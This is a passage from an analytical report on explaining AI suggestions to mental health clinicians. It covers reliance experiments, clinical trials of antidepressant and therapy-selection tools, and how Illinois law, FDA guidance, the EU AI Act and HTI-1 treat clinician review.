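| Support | Agreed with right predictions | Recovered from wrong predictions | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
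| Prediction with its probability | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Explanation written by an expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Explanation written by a language model | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Here the language model's explanations improved both kinds of reliance, which they did not do for lay people looking at skin. Judging from the percentages, the AI was right on 60% of the questions, so people who read its explanations did better than the AI alone. The verification account predicts this, but not that the experts' explanations would help so much less, since readers could check those too. The way an explanation is written must also matter. Even in this favourable case, people failed to correct more than half of the wrong predictions.

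The account fits some of the medical results. Lay people couldn't judge whether a mole's border was irregular, so a written explanation could only persuade them. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar pattern outside medicine. Explanations made people rely more on a language model's answers, including its wrong ones. But inconsistencies in an explanation, which a reader can spot without knowing the right answer, could reduce reliance on wrong answers.

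Other results fit less well. The radiologists followed wrong diagnoses as often with step-by-step reasons as with a short answer, even though a radiologist can compare each step with the scan. In the antidepressant experiment, a prescribing rule should be easier to check than a list of features, because a clinician can ask whether the rule is sound and whether it fits the patient. Clinicians who received wrong advice scored higher with the rules (0.327) than with the features (0.262), but the experiment did not rule out that this difference was due to chance.

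The dermatologists' mistakes suggest that a check has to be conclusive as well as easy. A clinician can quickly read a cited passage, but this shows only whether the answer matches the source. If a check is easy but inconclusive, she may feel that she has verified the answer when she has only verified something related to it.

### Which mental health suggestions a clinician can check

Clinicians can check few AI suggestions in mental health care both easily and conclusively. Whether they can depends more on the particular claim they want to confirm than on the type of software.

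| Suggestion | A quick check | What the check settles |
|---|---|---|
| Statement in a draft note | Read the linked passage and the lines after it | Whether the patient said it, unless the transcript is wrong |
| Dose in a draft reply | Compare it with the prescription | Whether the dose matches the record |
| Session rating for one observable action | Read that part of the transcript | Whether the therapist did it |
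| Session rating for empathy | Listen to a few minutes of the recording | Very little, because good raters can disagree |
| Drug recommendation | Look for a reason to avoid the drug | Whether to rule it out, but not whether it will work |
| Diagnosis | Ask the patient about the listed symptoms | Whether the symptoms are present, but not always what they amount to |
| Suicide-risk score | Confirm the listed factors in the record | Whether the factors are true, but not whether the patient is in danger |

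Explanations are most likely to improve decisions about the items in the top three rows. These items concern what somebody said, did or wrote down, so a link to the right passage can replace several minutes of searching. Clinicians still need to check separately for omissions.

Explanations can help clinicians rule out a recommended drug, but not confirm that it is the best of the suitable options. An explanation could include the line "no record of heart disease, mania or pregnancy" and link to the places the software searched. A psychiatrist who knows that the patient has had a manic episode would see the error. In the published example from the antidepressant experiment, the wrong recommendation was venlafaxine for a patient with heart disease caused by high blood pressure. An explanation that put those two facts side by side would have let a prescriber reject the drug in seconds. But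 if four drugs pass such checks, the psychiatrist can't use the explanation to confirm that the first will suit her patient better than the fourth.

Risk scores are the hardest case, because a false alarm can occur even when every factor listed is accurate. Designers could label the factors "check that these are correct" instead of "why this patient is at risk" to remind clinicians that the list is for finding errors in the record.

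Researchers could test the verification account in psychiatry by repeating the antidepressant experiment with three groups of clinicians. The first group would see a new explanation that names the facts that could rule the drug out and links to them in the record. The second would see one that is equally long and fluent but offers nothing to check. The third would see only the recommendation. Each clinician would answer first without help, so that the researchers could measure both kinds of reliance. Some of the wrong recommendations would have to pass every check, because the dermatologists did worst when a wrong answer seemed to have good support.

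## Trials of decision-support tools with patients

Experiments with invented or past cases can test whether clinicians choose well, but not whether their patients recover. Researchers have also tested suggestions about clinicians' current patients. In four such trials, two on antidepressants and two on psychological therapy, clinicians could always override the suggestions. Each trial compared care with a tool to care without it, but none compared the same suggestion with and without an explanation.

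### Choosing an antidepressant

In *Artificial Intelligence in Depression–Medication Enhancement (AID-ME)*, Benrimoh, Whitmore and colleagues (2025) tested Aifred, a system for choosing and adjusting treatment for depression. They randomly assigned 47 clinicians at nine sites in Canada and the United States to work with or without it. Clinicians in both groups received training in the treatment guidelines and saw patients' questionnaire results.

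Clinicians with Aifred also saw a list of treatments ranked by the patient's predicted chance of remission. The list gave percentages for eight common antidepressants and two combinations, and included other recommended treatments without percentages. A separate part of the software applied guideline rules at every visit, based on how the patient's symptoms had changed.

After up to 12 weeks, 12 of 42 patients in the Aifred group (28.6%) were in remission, versus none of 19 in the comparison group. The difference was statistically significant, but that result depends heavily on the comparison group having no remissions. Benrimoh and colleagues would have expected about 10% of that group, or roughly two people, to reach remission. If two had, the same test would have given a p-value of about 0.19, which is not significant.

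The trial ended early because the money ran out. Clinicians with Aifred had enrolled 53 patients by then and the others only 21, so the clinicians with the new tool may have been more motivated in general. The analysis also left out people without a second depression rating, who made up 21% of the Aifred group and 10% of the comparison group. If those who left early were doing badly, excluding them made Aifred look better than it was. But neither the patients nor the people who rated their depression knew which group they were in. Many of the researchers worked for Aifred's developer or owned shares in it.

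The predictions may have contributed little to the result. About 67% of clinicians opened them at the first visit, 7% at the second and almost none later, because the model could advise only on the initial choice. At least 68% opened the guideline section at each of the first four visits. The model also tended to favour escitalopram, a common first choice. These figures, like the counts of panels that counsellors opened in CAIA, show only what people looked at, and the paper's main text doesn't report how often clinicians prescribed the top-ranked drug.

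PETRUSHKA, developed at Oxford, gives patients a larger part in choosing an antidepressant. *Personalising Antidepressant Treatment for Unipolar Depression* (Ostinelli, Jaquiery and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. The patient says which side effects she most wants to avoid, while the clinician enters medical details and can rule out unsuitable drugs. The software then scores each remaining drug on how well it should work, how likely the patient is to keep taking it, and its side effects. These three scores count equally, and the patient's preferences determine how much each side effect counts towards the side-effect score.

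Suppose two invented drugs have these scores, where 1 is best:

| | Drug A | Drug B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected benefit | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Likelihood of continuing | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Avoiding nausea | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Avoiding weight gain | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| **Total if only nausea matters to the patient** | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| **Total if only weight gain matters to the patient** | 0.57 | 0.77 |

The patient's answer reverses the ranking, although the predictions stay the same.

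For each of three drugs, the screen shows the predicted chances of five side effects and the strength of the recommendation, marked by up to five dots. It reveals a drug's name only after the clinician and patient select it. This could stop a clinician from choosing a drug out of habit, but a clinician who forgot to rule out an unsuitable drug would not recognise it until after selecting it. The side-effect predictions partly explain the recommendations, because the patient can compare the figures with what she said she wanted, but she can't tell from them whether the predictions are right.

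The trial's results appeared in *JAMA* in March 2026. According to HCPLive's *PETRUSHKA Tool Improves Antidepressant Persistence in MDD, With Andrea Cipriani, MD, PhD* (2026), researchers randomly assigned 540 adults at 47 sites in Brazil, Canada and the UK to PETRUSHKA or usual care. ConsultantLive's *PETRUSHKA Tool Improves Antidepressant Continuation, With Andrea Cipriani, MD, PhD* puts the number at 520. By eight weeks, 41 of 241 patients (17%) in the PETRUSHKA group had stopped their antidepressant, compared with 69 of 252 (27%) in usual care. Side effects accounted for most of the difference, leading 22 patients to stop in the PETRUSHKA group and 39 in usual care.

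Those eight-week figures leave out 30 people from the PETRUSHKA group and 17 from usual care. If all 30 had stopped their drug and none of the 17 had, about 26% of each group would have stopped. That extreme is unlikely, but it shows how much the result depends on the missing people being similar to the rest.

The evidence on symptoms is weaker. ConsultantLive reports no significant difference in depression or anxiety at eight weeks. At 24 weeks, the average PHQ-9 score was 7.1 with PETRUSHKA and 9.2 with usual care. However, Gratzer notes in *From the Editor*, a commentary on the trial, that this comparison covers 129 people in each group, less than half of those who enrolled.

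Patients and clinicians also knew who was using the tool. A patient who has just picked a drug from a personalised list may put up with a dry mouth for longer because she feels the drug is right for her. The researchers considered a double-blind trial unethical because a placebo version would have made random recommendations that could harm people. A comparison tool could instead ask the same questions about side effects and list suitable drugs in the order that guidelines recommend.

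### Choosing a form of therapy

In *Digital tool that personalises antidepressant treatment significantly improves outcomes* (2026), the University of Oxford calls PETRUSHKA the first mental health prediction tool shown to be effective. This claim is hard to reconcile with a larger trial in English talking-therapy services, which reported a benefit more than four years earlier.

Most patients in these services receive stepped care, in which they begin with low-intensity treatment, such as guided self-help, and move on to longer therapy if they need it. Delgadillo, Ali and colleagues (2021), in *Stratified Care vs Stepped Care for Depression*, tested software designed to identify patients who should start with high-intensity therapy. The software estimates each patient's chance of remission from questionnaire scores, employment status, ethnicity and personality traits, and classifies those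 with a poor outlook as "complex." It recommends high-intensity therapy for these patients and for people with certain disorders, such as post-traumatic stress disorder.

The researchers randomly assigned 30 clinicians to see the recommendation during telephone assessments or to follow stepped care without it. The clinicians who saw it had an extra hour of training on how the algorithm reached its decisions and how to discuss the recommendation with patients. This group assessed 583 patients, and the other group assessed 368.

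The trial is unusually informative about whether clinicians followed the advice, because the researchers also worked out what the software would have recommended in the comparison group:

| | Clinicians saw the recommendation | Clinicians did not see it |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment matched the recommendation | 89.7% | 63.3% |
| Patient started high-intensity therapy | 56.9% | 29.1% |
| Depression improved | 52.3% | 45.1% |

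The gap of 26 percentage points between the groups is a better estimate of the advice's influence than the 90% of the time that clinicians followed it, which greatly exaggerates that influence because they would have made the same choice for most of these patients anyway. Even advice that clinicians appreciate may change very little. In *Qualitative analysis of clinicians’ perspectives*, most clinicians found TREAT, a guideline-based aid for treating psychosis, helpful in consultations, but its recommendations didn't seem to change most of their treatment decisions.

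The depression results cover 802 patients who had clinically significant symptoms at the start. Patients counted as improved if their PHQ-9 score fell by at least six points and ended below 10. The overall benefit was statistically significant. The researchers had expected complex patients to gain most, but the difference was significant only among the other patients, of whom 58.3% improved with the software and 48.3% without it. There were only 225 complex patients, so the trial could easily have missed a benefit for them.

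The software also nearly doubled the share of patients who began with high-intensity therapy and raised the average number of sessions from 5.8 to 7.1. At least 172 of the 332 patients who received high-intensity therapy in the software group were not complex cases. Patients' outcomes may have improved because more of them received intensive therapy, not because the software chose the right patients for it. To separate these explanations, researchers could give a comparison group the same number of high-intensity places and let clinicians decide who gets them.

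The Trier Treatment Navigator, from a university clinic in Germany, advises therapists on how to conduct cognitive behavioural therapy. *Precision Mental Health and Data-Informed Decision Support in Psychological Therapy* (Lutz, Schaffrath and colleagues, 2023) describes how it finds the past patients who most resemble a new one and compares how well they did with different strategies. A graph shows the therapist whether a problem-solving approach, a motivational approach or a mixture had the best results. The graph also explains the advice, because it shows that similar patients did better with the suggested strategy. During treatment, the system compares the patient's symptoms with their expected course and displays a warning if the patient is doing badly. The therapist can then open worksheets and example videos.

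In *Prospective evaluation of a clinical decision support system in psychological therapy* (2021), Schwartz, Deisenhofer and colleagues report a trial with 538 patients. For 335 of them, the therapist had access to the system. Patients did about 0.3 standard deviations better when their therapist followed the recommended strategy for the first ten sessions, but the feedback during treatment had no overall effect on outcomes.

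Each Trier therapist treated some patients with the system and some without it. This keeps a few very good therapists from skewing the result, but the therapists may have applied what they learned from the system to all their patients, which would hide a benefit. The AID-ME and stratified-care researchers avoided this by assigning each clinician to only one group. But both trials had another problem, because the clinicians with the new tool enrolled far more patients than the other clinicians did.

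### Patients whose therapists followed the advice

The 0.3 figure from Trier does not isolate the effect of the advice, because researchers randomly assigned access to the system but therapists chose when to follow it. Their reasons for following the advice or not may also have affected the outcome, a problem known as confounding.

Suppose 200 patients have therapists who see a recommendation. Half are straightforward cases, and 60% of them will improve whatever the therapist does. The other half are complicated, and 30% will improve. The advice makes no difference to anyone, but therapists follow it more often in straightforward cases:

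| | Straightforward | Complicated | Patients who improve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice followed | 80 | 40 | 60 of 120 (50%) |
| Advice not followed | 20 | 60 | 30 of 80 (37.5%) |

The advice seems to have helped one patient in eight, although it had no effect. A randomised comparison would avoid this mistake. If the therapists of another 200 similar patients never saw the advice, 45% of those patients would improve, the same percentage as among all 200 patients whose therapists saw it.

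Comparing patients whose therapists followed a tool's advice with patients whose therapists rejected it can bias the results in either direction. A therapist might reject good advice because she knows the patient has just lost his home, and he may then do badly because of that loss. This would make the advice look better than it was. But if she rejects bad advice and her patient recovers, her useful override makes the tool look worse. Statistical adjustment can help only with reasons that somebody recorded.

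Lutz and colleagues summarise several older studies that compared outcomes between patients who received the treatment a model would have recommended and those who didn't. When researchers tested a model for post-traumatic stress disorder on the same 317 patients they had used to build it, the difference was 0.40 standard deviations. For a model that chose between two types of therapy, tested on 413 patients not used to build it, the difference was only 0.09 and not statistically significant. Testing on new patients gives a more realistic estimate of a model's performance, but it doesn't remove confounding, because the patients weren't randomly assigned to their treatments.

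### Which part of the tool helped

A hospital deciding whether to buy one of these tools may not need to know why it works. If a large, well-run trial shows that patients do better with it, the hospital can use the whole package. A designer deciding what to put on the screen needs to know more, because each package contains several things that could have helped:

| Trial | What the tool group had that the other group lacked | Another possible reason for a benefit |
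|---|---|---|
| AID-ME | Predictions and guideline advice based on the patient's progress | Clinicians adjusted treatment sooner |
| PETRUSHKA | Predictions, set questions about side effects and a joint choice | Patients felt more committed to the drug |
| Stratified care | A recommendation and an extra hour of training | More patients had intensive therapy |
| Trier | Strategy advice, warnings and practical materials | Therapists noticed deterioration earlier |

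None of these trials can show that an explanation caused a benefit. In PETRUSHKA, for example, the side-effect figures may have helped patients choose, but so may the conversation about them. Gratzer wonders whether the main lesson is the familiar one that patients do better when they have more say.

According to ConsultantLive, Andrea Cipriani, who led the trial, acknowledged that it could not separate the effect of better drug matching from that of shared decision-making. He said this would take a much larger sample and a different design, such as a factorial trial. One group would get both the predictions and the questions about preferences, one only the predictions, one only the questions, and one neither. His team is planning a double-blind study of the question.

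Even that study would leave the explanation untested if everyone who saw a prediction saw the same reasons for it.

### A trial of the explanation itself

In a trial with real patients, researchers could vary only the explanation, as Stan and colleagues advise. All clinicians would use the same model, ask patients the same questions and arrange the same follow-up, but only half would see reasons for the model's suggestions. The others could see a neutral sentence of similar length, like the placebo in the antidepressant vignette experiment.

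It would be best for each clinician to use one version of the tool, with or without explanations, for the whole trial. A psychiatrist who learned from an explanation that the model overlooks old episodes of mania would remember this when reviewing later suggestions without explanations. Someone who doesn't know the clinician's group could enrol the patients to prevent uneven recruitment.

The researchers would also need to know which suggestions were wrong, and they can't give patients bad advice on purpose. They could add simulated patients to the clinicians' worklists, with the clinicians' consent but without telling them which patients are simulated. Some errors in the suggestions for these patients should be visible in the explanation, such as a missing diagnosis, and others should come with reasons that look sound. For real patients, independent specialists could review every suggestion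 and step in before a dangerous prescription took effect. Their reviews would also show how often the model made mistakes in ordinary use.

The trial would need far fewer cases to measure errors than to measure recovery. Suppose clinicians reject 40% of wrong suggestions without an explanation and 60% with one. About 95 wrong suggestions in each group would give the researchers an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the explanation also raised the share of patients who recover from 50% to 53%, they would need about 4,350 patients in each group to have the same chance of detecting that difference, whereas AID-ME analysed 61 patients in total. Both figures apply only if every case is independent, so a trial in which each clinician sees many patients would need more.

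A small trial could therefore establish whether an explanation helps clinicians catch errors, and a larger one could follow if the explanation helped. A model whose reasons the screen can show in full would be a sensible place to start. *Precision medicine for depression* (Mulsant, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a possible candidate, a decision tree for patients who haven't responded to an antidepressant after four weeks. It separates those most and least likely to respond by week 12 using four facts: how much their symptoms have improved, their physical health, whether they have post-traumatic stress disorder, and whether genetic test results are available to guide the choice of drug. A clinician could check every step that led to the suggestion. The researchers built the tree from data on 1,307 US veterans, and it still needs testing on other patients before anyone uses it in a trial.

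## What the law requires of a clinician's review

Several laws and regulations already cover how people review AI suggestions. Some require a clinician to approve the suggestion, while others require someone to explain it.

| Rule | Whom it binds | Must a clinician approve? | Must someone explain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois therapy act | Therapists and counsellors, but apparently not physicians | Yes, for recommendations and treatment plans | No |
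| Fourth US criterion for exempt software | Developers who want to avoid medical device rules | No | Yes, enough for a clinician to review the basis of a recommendation |
| EU AI Act, Articles 13, 14 and 26 | Developers and users of high-risk systems | No, but a person must be able to override the output | Yes, enough to interpret the output |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Organisations that use certain high-risk systems | No | Yes, to the affected person on request |
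| US health-record rule | Developers of certified record software | No | Only about the model in general |

No single rule in the table requires both, although a clinic could be affected by more than one.

### Approval without an explanation in Illinois

The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* took effect on 1 August 2025. It lets licensed professionals use AI for administrative work, such as billing, and for "supplementary support," such as keeping therapy notes. The professional remains fully responsible for everything the system produces. Before AI records or transcribes a session, the client must receive written notice of the AI's purpose and consent to its use. Accepting general terms of use doesn't count as consent.

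The act bars professionals from letting AI do four things:

1. make independent therapeutic decisions
2. interact directly with clients in therapeutic communication
3. generate therapeutic recommendations or treatment plans without the professional's review and approval
4. detect emotions or mental states

The act doesn't define "review." Suppose software proposes 12 sessions of exposure therapy for a client with panic disorder and gives no reasons. A counsellor who reads the plan, finds it sensible and clicks "approve" appears to have done what the act requires. She is then fully responsible for the plan, but nothing in the act entitles her to know why the software proposed it. She could also have missed a mistake, as reviewers did in the tests of draft replies.

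Draft replies are harder to classify. The act allows AI to draft messages about logistics if they contain no therapeutic advice. A draft about how to handle a panic attack contains such advice. The counsellor could argue that because she sent the message herself, the AI never interacted with the client, but the act doesn't settle this.

The state's Department of Financial and Professional Regulation (IDFPR) can investigate violations and, after a hearing, impose a penalty of up to $10,000 per violation, depending on the harm done. In *Gov Pritzker Signs Legislation Prohibiting AI Therapy in Illinois* (2025), the department presents the act as protecting both patients and the jobs of qualified providers.

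### Psychiatrists and symptom-detecting tools

The act's definition of a licensed professional lists psychologists, social workers, counsellors and advanced practice psychiatric nurses, then adds anyone else the state authorises to provide therapy "except for a physician." Psychiatrists are physicians, so the four restrictions seem not to apply to them. Under the act, a psychiatric nurse would need to approve an AI-generated treatment plan, but a psychiatrist would not. Psychiatrists still have to meet the ordinary standards of medical practice.

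The act also allows only licensed professionals to provide therapy to the public. Because it doesn't count physicians among them, a literal reading would stop psychiatrists from offering psychotherapy. Legislators probably meant medical licensing law to govern physicians, but they didn't write that into the act.

The ban on detecting emotions or mental states could affect many of the tools in this report. Unlike the rule on treatment plans, it has no exception for outputs that a professional reviews. A psychologist in Illinois who used software to detect depression from a client's voice could therefore break the law even if the software explained each result well and she checked every one.

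The act doesn't define "mental state," so its reach is uncertain. A program that scores a transcript for depressed mood seems to detect one. A suicide-risk model that uses past diagnoses and prescriptions predicts an event, which is arguably different. An AI scribe may or may not detect a mental state, depending on what it bases its notes on. If the client says "I've been anxious all week," the scribe can record her statement, but if it writes "anxious" because her voice shook, it has inferred how she felt.

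This is stricter about a symptom score that a clinician can correct than about an unexplained treatment plan, although she may find the score easier to check against what the client said.

### Other states and enforcement

Seven states had banned AI therapy chatbots by November 2026, according to Ruder's *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (2026). Nevada's law came into force a month before the Illinois act. The Nevada law prohibits AI systems designed to provide therapy and limits how professionals use AI, as Wilson Sonsini's *Nevada Passes Law Limiting AI Use for Mental and Behavioral Healthcare* (2025) explains. The other five states acted in 2026.

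Colorado's law is the closest to the Illinois act. It also requires a professional to review and approve recommendations and treatment plans, according to the summary in Colorado General Assembly's *Psychotherapy Artificial Intelligence Restrictions* (2026). But unlike the Illinois act, it lets AI take part in therapeutic communication if the professional and the client are both interacting with it in real time. Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1195* (2026) also requires written notice before AI records or transcribes a session.

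According to *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (Becker's Behavioral Health, 2026), Rhode Island will bar licensed providers from using AI to make independent therapeutic decisions or treatment plans starting in January 2027. The article also reports that Maine's law concerns therapy offered without a licensed professional, and Tennessee's concerns AI that claims to be a qualified professional. Vermont prohibits AI from delivering mental health services independently, except in some approved research, according to Digital Health Insights (2026).

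California's approach isn't limited to therapy. Holland & Knight's *The AI Doctor Will See You Now* (2026) reports that a new law, AB 1979, requires licensed providers to exercise independent professional judgement when AI decision support informs care. This requires more than approval, because a psychiatrist who accepts every suggestion has approved them all but may not have judged any of them independently. Independent judgement would be hard to prove, though, since the audit log can look the same whether or not the clinician considered a suggestion carefully before accepting it.

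Utah is moving in the other direction. In March 2026 it agreed to a one-year pilot in which a chatbot can authorise refills of psychiatric drugs. In a separate Utah pilot for acne prescriptions, physicians first review every prescription and may eventually review only a sample, as small as 10%. To move to the next stage, the AI's decisions must match physicians' decisions 95% of the time, and it must miss none of the warning signs that should stop a prescription. Unlike the Illinois act, the acne pilot ties the amount of review to measured performance.

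No penalties under the Illinois act have been widely reported so far. The most prominent enforcement case is from Pennsylvania, where the state sued Character Technologies in May 2026 over a chatbot that allegedly claimed to be a licensed psychiatrist. Mondaq's *Character Flaw* notes that the suit relies on the state's medical practice law and doesn't allege a breach of any AI law. The suit also concerns a chatbot that spoke directly to the public, so it won't show how much checking a clinician must do before she approves an AI suggestion.

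### The basis of a recommendation under US device law

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if it is meant to diagnose or treat disease. Federal law exempts clinical decision support software that meets four criteria. The software must not analyse medical images or signals, must work with medical information, and must give recommendations to a health professional. The fourth criterion is that the software must let the professional independently review the basis of each recommendation, so that she doesn't rely primarily on the software.

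The fourth criterion encourages developers to explain their software, but it doesn't ban software without explanations. A tool that fails the criterion counts as a device, and its developer may still sell it after meeting the FDA's device requirements. The criterion also puts no duty on the clinician, who can ignore the explanation.

FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is the agency's final guidance on the exemption. It isn't binding, and developers can meet the fourth criterion in other ways. In the current version, dated 29 January, FDA (2026) recommends that they provide:

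- the software's purpose, its intended users and the patients it is for
- the information it needs, with instructions on how to obtain it and how good the data must be
- a plain-language account of how developers built and tested it, including the data they used and the results of clinical studies
- relevant information about the individual patient, including any missing or unexpected data

The guidance adds that clinicians will understand a recommendation better if they can see how the software applied its logic to the patient. In one of its examples, a tool that recommends follow-up after a mammogram fails the fourth criterion partly because the clinician can't see which variables most influenced the recommendation. A feature attribution could supply that information. But the guidance doesn't call for proof that an explanation is faithful or helps clinicians reject wrong advice. It says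 only that some developers may need to test usability.

According to the guidance, automation bias can make clinicians follow wrong advice, or fail to act because the software didn't prompt them. The FDA considers the bias more likely in urgent situations, when clinicians have too little time to think about other information. Software for critical, time-sensitive decisions therefore fails the fourth criterion, even with an excellent explanation.

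### What changed from 2022

| Topic | 2022 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| A single recommendation | Fails the third criterion | Still fails, but the FDA won't enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate |
| A risk score | Fails the third criterion | No general rule, and the FDA won't enforce the device rules for several examples |
| Time-critical use | Fails the third and fourth criteria | Mainly an issue for the fourth criterion |
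| Description of the method | A summary of the logic or methods | A summary of the general approach, in as much detail as the user needs |

Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, welcome the lighter disclosure for companies with complex or proprietary software. They also question whether the FDA has put innovation ahead of patient safety, because risk scores can harm patients if they aren't properly validated.

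In its 2022 guidance, FDA said that automation bias may be more likely when software gives one answer instead of a list. The 2026 version drops this claim. The experiment with radiologists calls that claim into question, because those who saw a list were more likely to follow a wrong first choice.

According to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), the FDA still cites only one paper, from 2004, to support its concern about automation bias. The concern is reasonable, though, because newer experiments have found that wrong advice can make clinicians' decisions worse.

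The older guidance also listed software that identifies possible opioid addiction as an example of a device. The new list leaves it out, but this doesn't make such software exempt. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the guidance doesn't explain how AI products can meet the criteria. The guidance mentions AI only as one of several methods that software might use.

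### An antidepressant ranking

One of the FDA's examples resembles the antidepressant tools in the trials. The software ranks treatments for depression by comparing a patient's diagnosis and background with results from a database of clinical studies. A ranked list is acceptable under the third criterion, and the software shows the clinician which facts from the record it used. It still counts as a device because it doesn't provide the full study reports, and it doesn't identify the studies that best match the patient or other considerations, such as warnings from the drugs' labels.

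A similar example for chemotherapy drugs qualifies for the exemption because the software supplies all of this. It also explains the order of the list and briefly describes the strength of each study. The depression tool could probably qualify too if its developer added the same information, without changing the ranking.

This solution suits software that looks up studies. A system like Aifred, which predicts each patient's chance of remission, may have no short list of matching studies to show, so its developer would need to explain the prediction another way. Cooley lists predicting a patient's response to treatment as a device function, but the FDA's guidance is less strict. In one of its examples, software that predicts which class of allergy drug is likely to work best for a patient is exempt if it also meets the fourth criterion. None of the FDA's examples of exempt software is for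 depression.

Patients and clinicians choose from PETRUSHKA's recommendations together. The FDA treats software that gives patients recommendations as a device, however well it explains them, but the guidance doesn't address how this applies to a screen that both people use.

Even the information the FDA wants would mainly help a psychiatrist rule out drugs, not confirm that the top-ranked drug is best for her patient.

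### A suicide-risk alert

The Vanderbilt score would not have been exempt under the 2022 guidance, because any risk score for a specific condition failed the third criterion. Under the 2026 guidance, whether it is exempt depends largely on how soon the predicted event might happen and how quickly the clinician must respond.

The FDA won't enforce the device rules for one tool that predicts future cardiovascular events, but it will if the same tool predicts an event within 24 hours. It also won't enforce the rules for software that estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant. The Vanderbilt model predicts suicide attempts within 30 days, which falls between the 24-hour and 90-day examples. Covington notes that the FDA hasn't said when a decision becomes time-critical.

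In another, stricter example, software that detects a life-threatening condition such as stroke or sepsis and alerts a clinician is a device. A pop-up about suicide risk resembles this, although the Vanderbilt alert prompts a screening at an appointment already under way. A monthly list like REACH VET's looks less urgent. The same score could therefore be exempt in a monthly report but regulated in an alert that requires an immediate response.

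An alert that shows only "elevated suicide risk score" would probably fail the fourth criterion, because the clinician can't review its basis. Adding the main factors, any missing data and the validation results would help. But if the FDA considered the decision time-critical, the alert would not be exempt even with a full explanation.

The FDA asks for study results that let clinicians judge how well a tool would work for their own patients, but it doesn't specifically require developers to report the share of flags that turn out to be right.

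### The EU AI Act

The main duties in the European Union's AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems. Article 13 requires developers to make these systems transparent enough for users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions for use must cover accuracy, known risks and, where applicable, the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output. These requirements are weaker than a requirement to show reasons for every suggestion.

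Article 14 requires systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, and override it or stop the system. A screen with only an "accept" button would make such oversight difficult. But being aware of automation bias may not be enough, since the prescribers in the antidepressant experiment were about as confident when they received wrong advice as when they received none.

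Article 26 applies to the organisation that uses the system, such as a hospital. The organisation must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months if it controls them. None of these articles requires a clinician to approve every output.

A system can be high-risk because it is a regulated product that needs assessment by an outside body, or because its use is listed in the Act. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment usually needs such an assessment under EU device law. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) in The National Law Review, an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

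| Tool | Likely status | Duties begin |
|---|---|---|
| Antidepressant ranking or suicide-risk score | High-risk as a medical device | August 2028 |
| Triage of emergency patients | High-risk as a listed use | December 2027 |
| Software that infers a patient's emotions from her voice | High-risk as a listed use | December 2027 |
| Ratings that an employer uses to evaluate therapists | High-risk as a listed use | December 2027 |
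| Scribe that only drafts notes | Usually not high-risk | Not applicable |

The EU AI Act's definition of emotion recognition is narrower than the Illinois act's ban. It covers only inferences from biometric data, such as a voice or a face, so it excludes software that reads emotions from a written transcript. The EU Act also bans emotion recognition in the workplace, except for medical or safety reasons. This ban could affect software that judges a therapist's empathy from her tone of voice.

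Article 86 gives people significantly affected by certain decisions the right to have the organisation explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers only systems on the Act's list. If an emergency department uses AI to decide that a suicidal man can wait, he may be able to ask for an explanation. But a woman whose psychiatrist used an AI ranking to choose her drug would have no right to one under Article 86 if the software were high-risk only as a medical device. Because the explanation comes after the decision, it would be too late to help the clinician review the suggestion.

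### What health-record software must disclose

Many clinicians see risk scores inside electronic health records, where another US rule, HTI-1, may apply. The federal health department published it in January 2024 for developers who want official certification for their record software. The rule covers predictive tools and has applied since January 2025.

When a developer supplies a predictive tool as part of its certified software, users must be able to see 31 items of information about it. These include the tool's purpose, uses to avoid, the data developers used to build it, how they checked it for fairness, and how well it performed in tests. The rule doesn't require developers to explain individual predictions. A psychiatrist could learn what kinds of patients' data developers used to build a suicide-risk model, but not why the model flagged a particular patient.

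The disclosures can also be incomplete. If a hospital adds its own model or buys one from another company, the record software must have a place for the same information, but the software's developer doesn't always have to supply it. The rule also lets developers choose which performance measures to report, so they could give a model's AUC without saying that only one in 20 of its flags is right.

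In December 2025, the department proposed removing these disclosure requirements as part of a wider reduction in certification rules. A hospital that wants the information would be safer requiring it in the purchase contract, along with the share of flags that were correct among patients like its own.

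## Whether explanations make anyone more accountable

When a therapist approves a plan that harms her client, the client may want to know who is responsible, why they chose the plan, whether the choice was reasonable, and who will put things right. These questions match the four parts of accountability.

No published study seems to have measured whether explanations make anyone more accountable in mental health care. The closest work is interviews and opinion papers. Researchers have run experiments on legal blame in cancer care and radiology, but those didn't compare the same AI suggestion with and without an explanation.

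### What an explanation adds

An explanation does little to identify who is responsible. The therapist already signs the plan, and a list of factors doesn't identify the people who designed the software or decided which records it could read. In *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, patients wanted a clearly identifiable doctor to be responsible. The doctors accepted this but pointed out that they had no control over how the AI systems worked.

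Explanations can help clinicians give reasons for their decisions. A clinician interviewed for *Clinical implementation of suicide risk prediction models in healthcare* spoke of the need to make the right decision for very high-risk patients and to document why. But the software's reasons for a score may not be the clinician's reasons for a decision. "Recent emergency visit" may explain a high score, but not why a psychiatrist sent the patient home. If she copies that line into her notes, they won't show whether she had a reason of her own.

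A saved explanation shows part of what a clinician could see at the time, which others need to know to judge her fairly. However, one of the ten physicians interviewed for *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (2025) worried that recording whether they had accepted or rejected the AI's advice could affect their liability. All ten worried that relying on AI without critical thought could count as negligence.

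An explanation can help someone find an error, such as another patient's overdose entered in this patient's record. Somebody still has to correct the record, review the patient's treatment and report the problem to the developer.

### Reconstructing one decision

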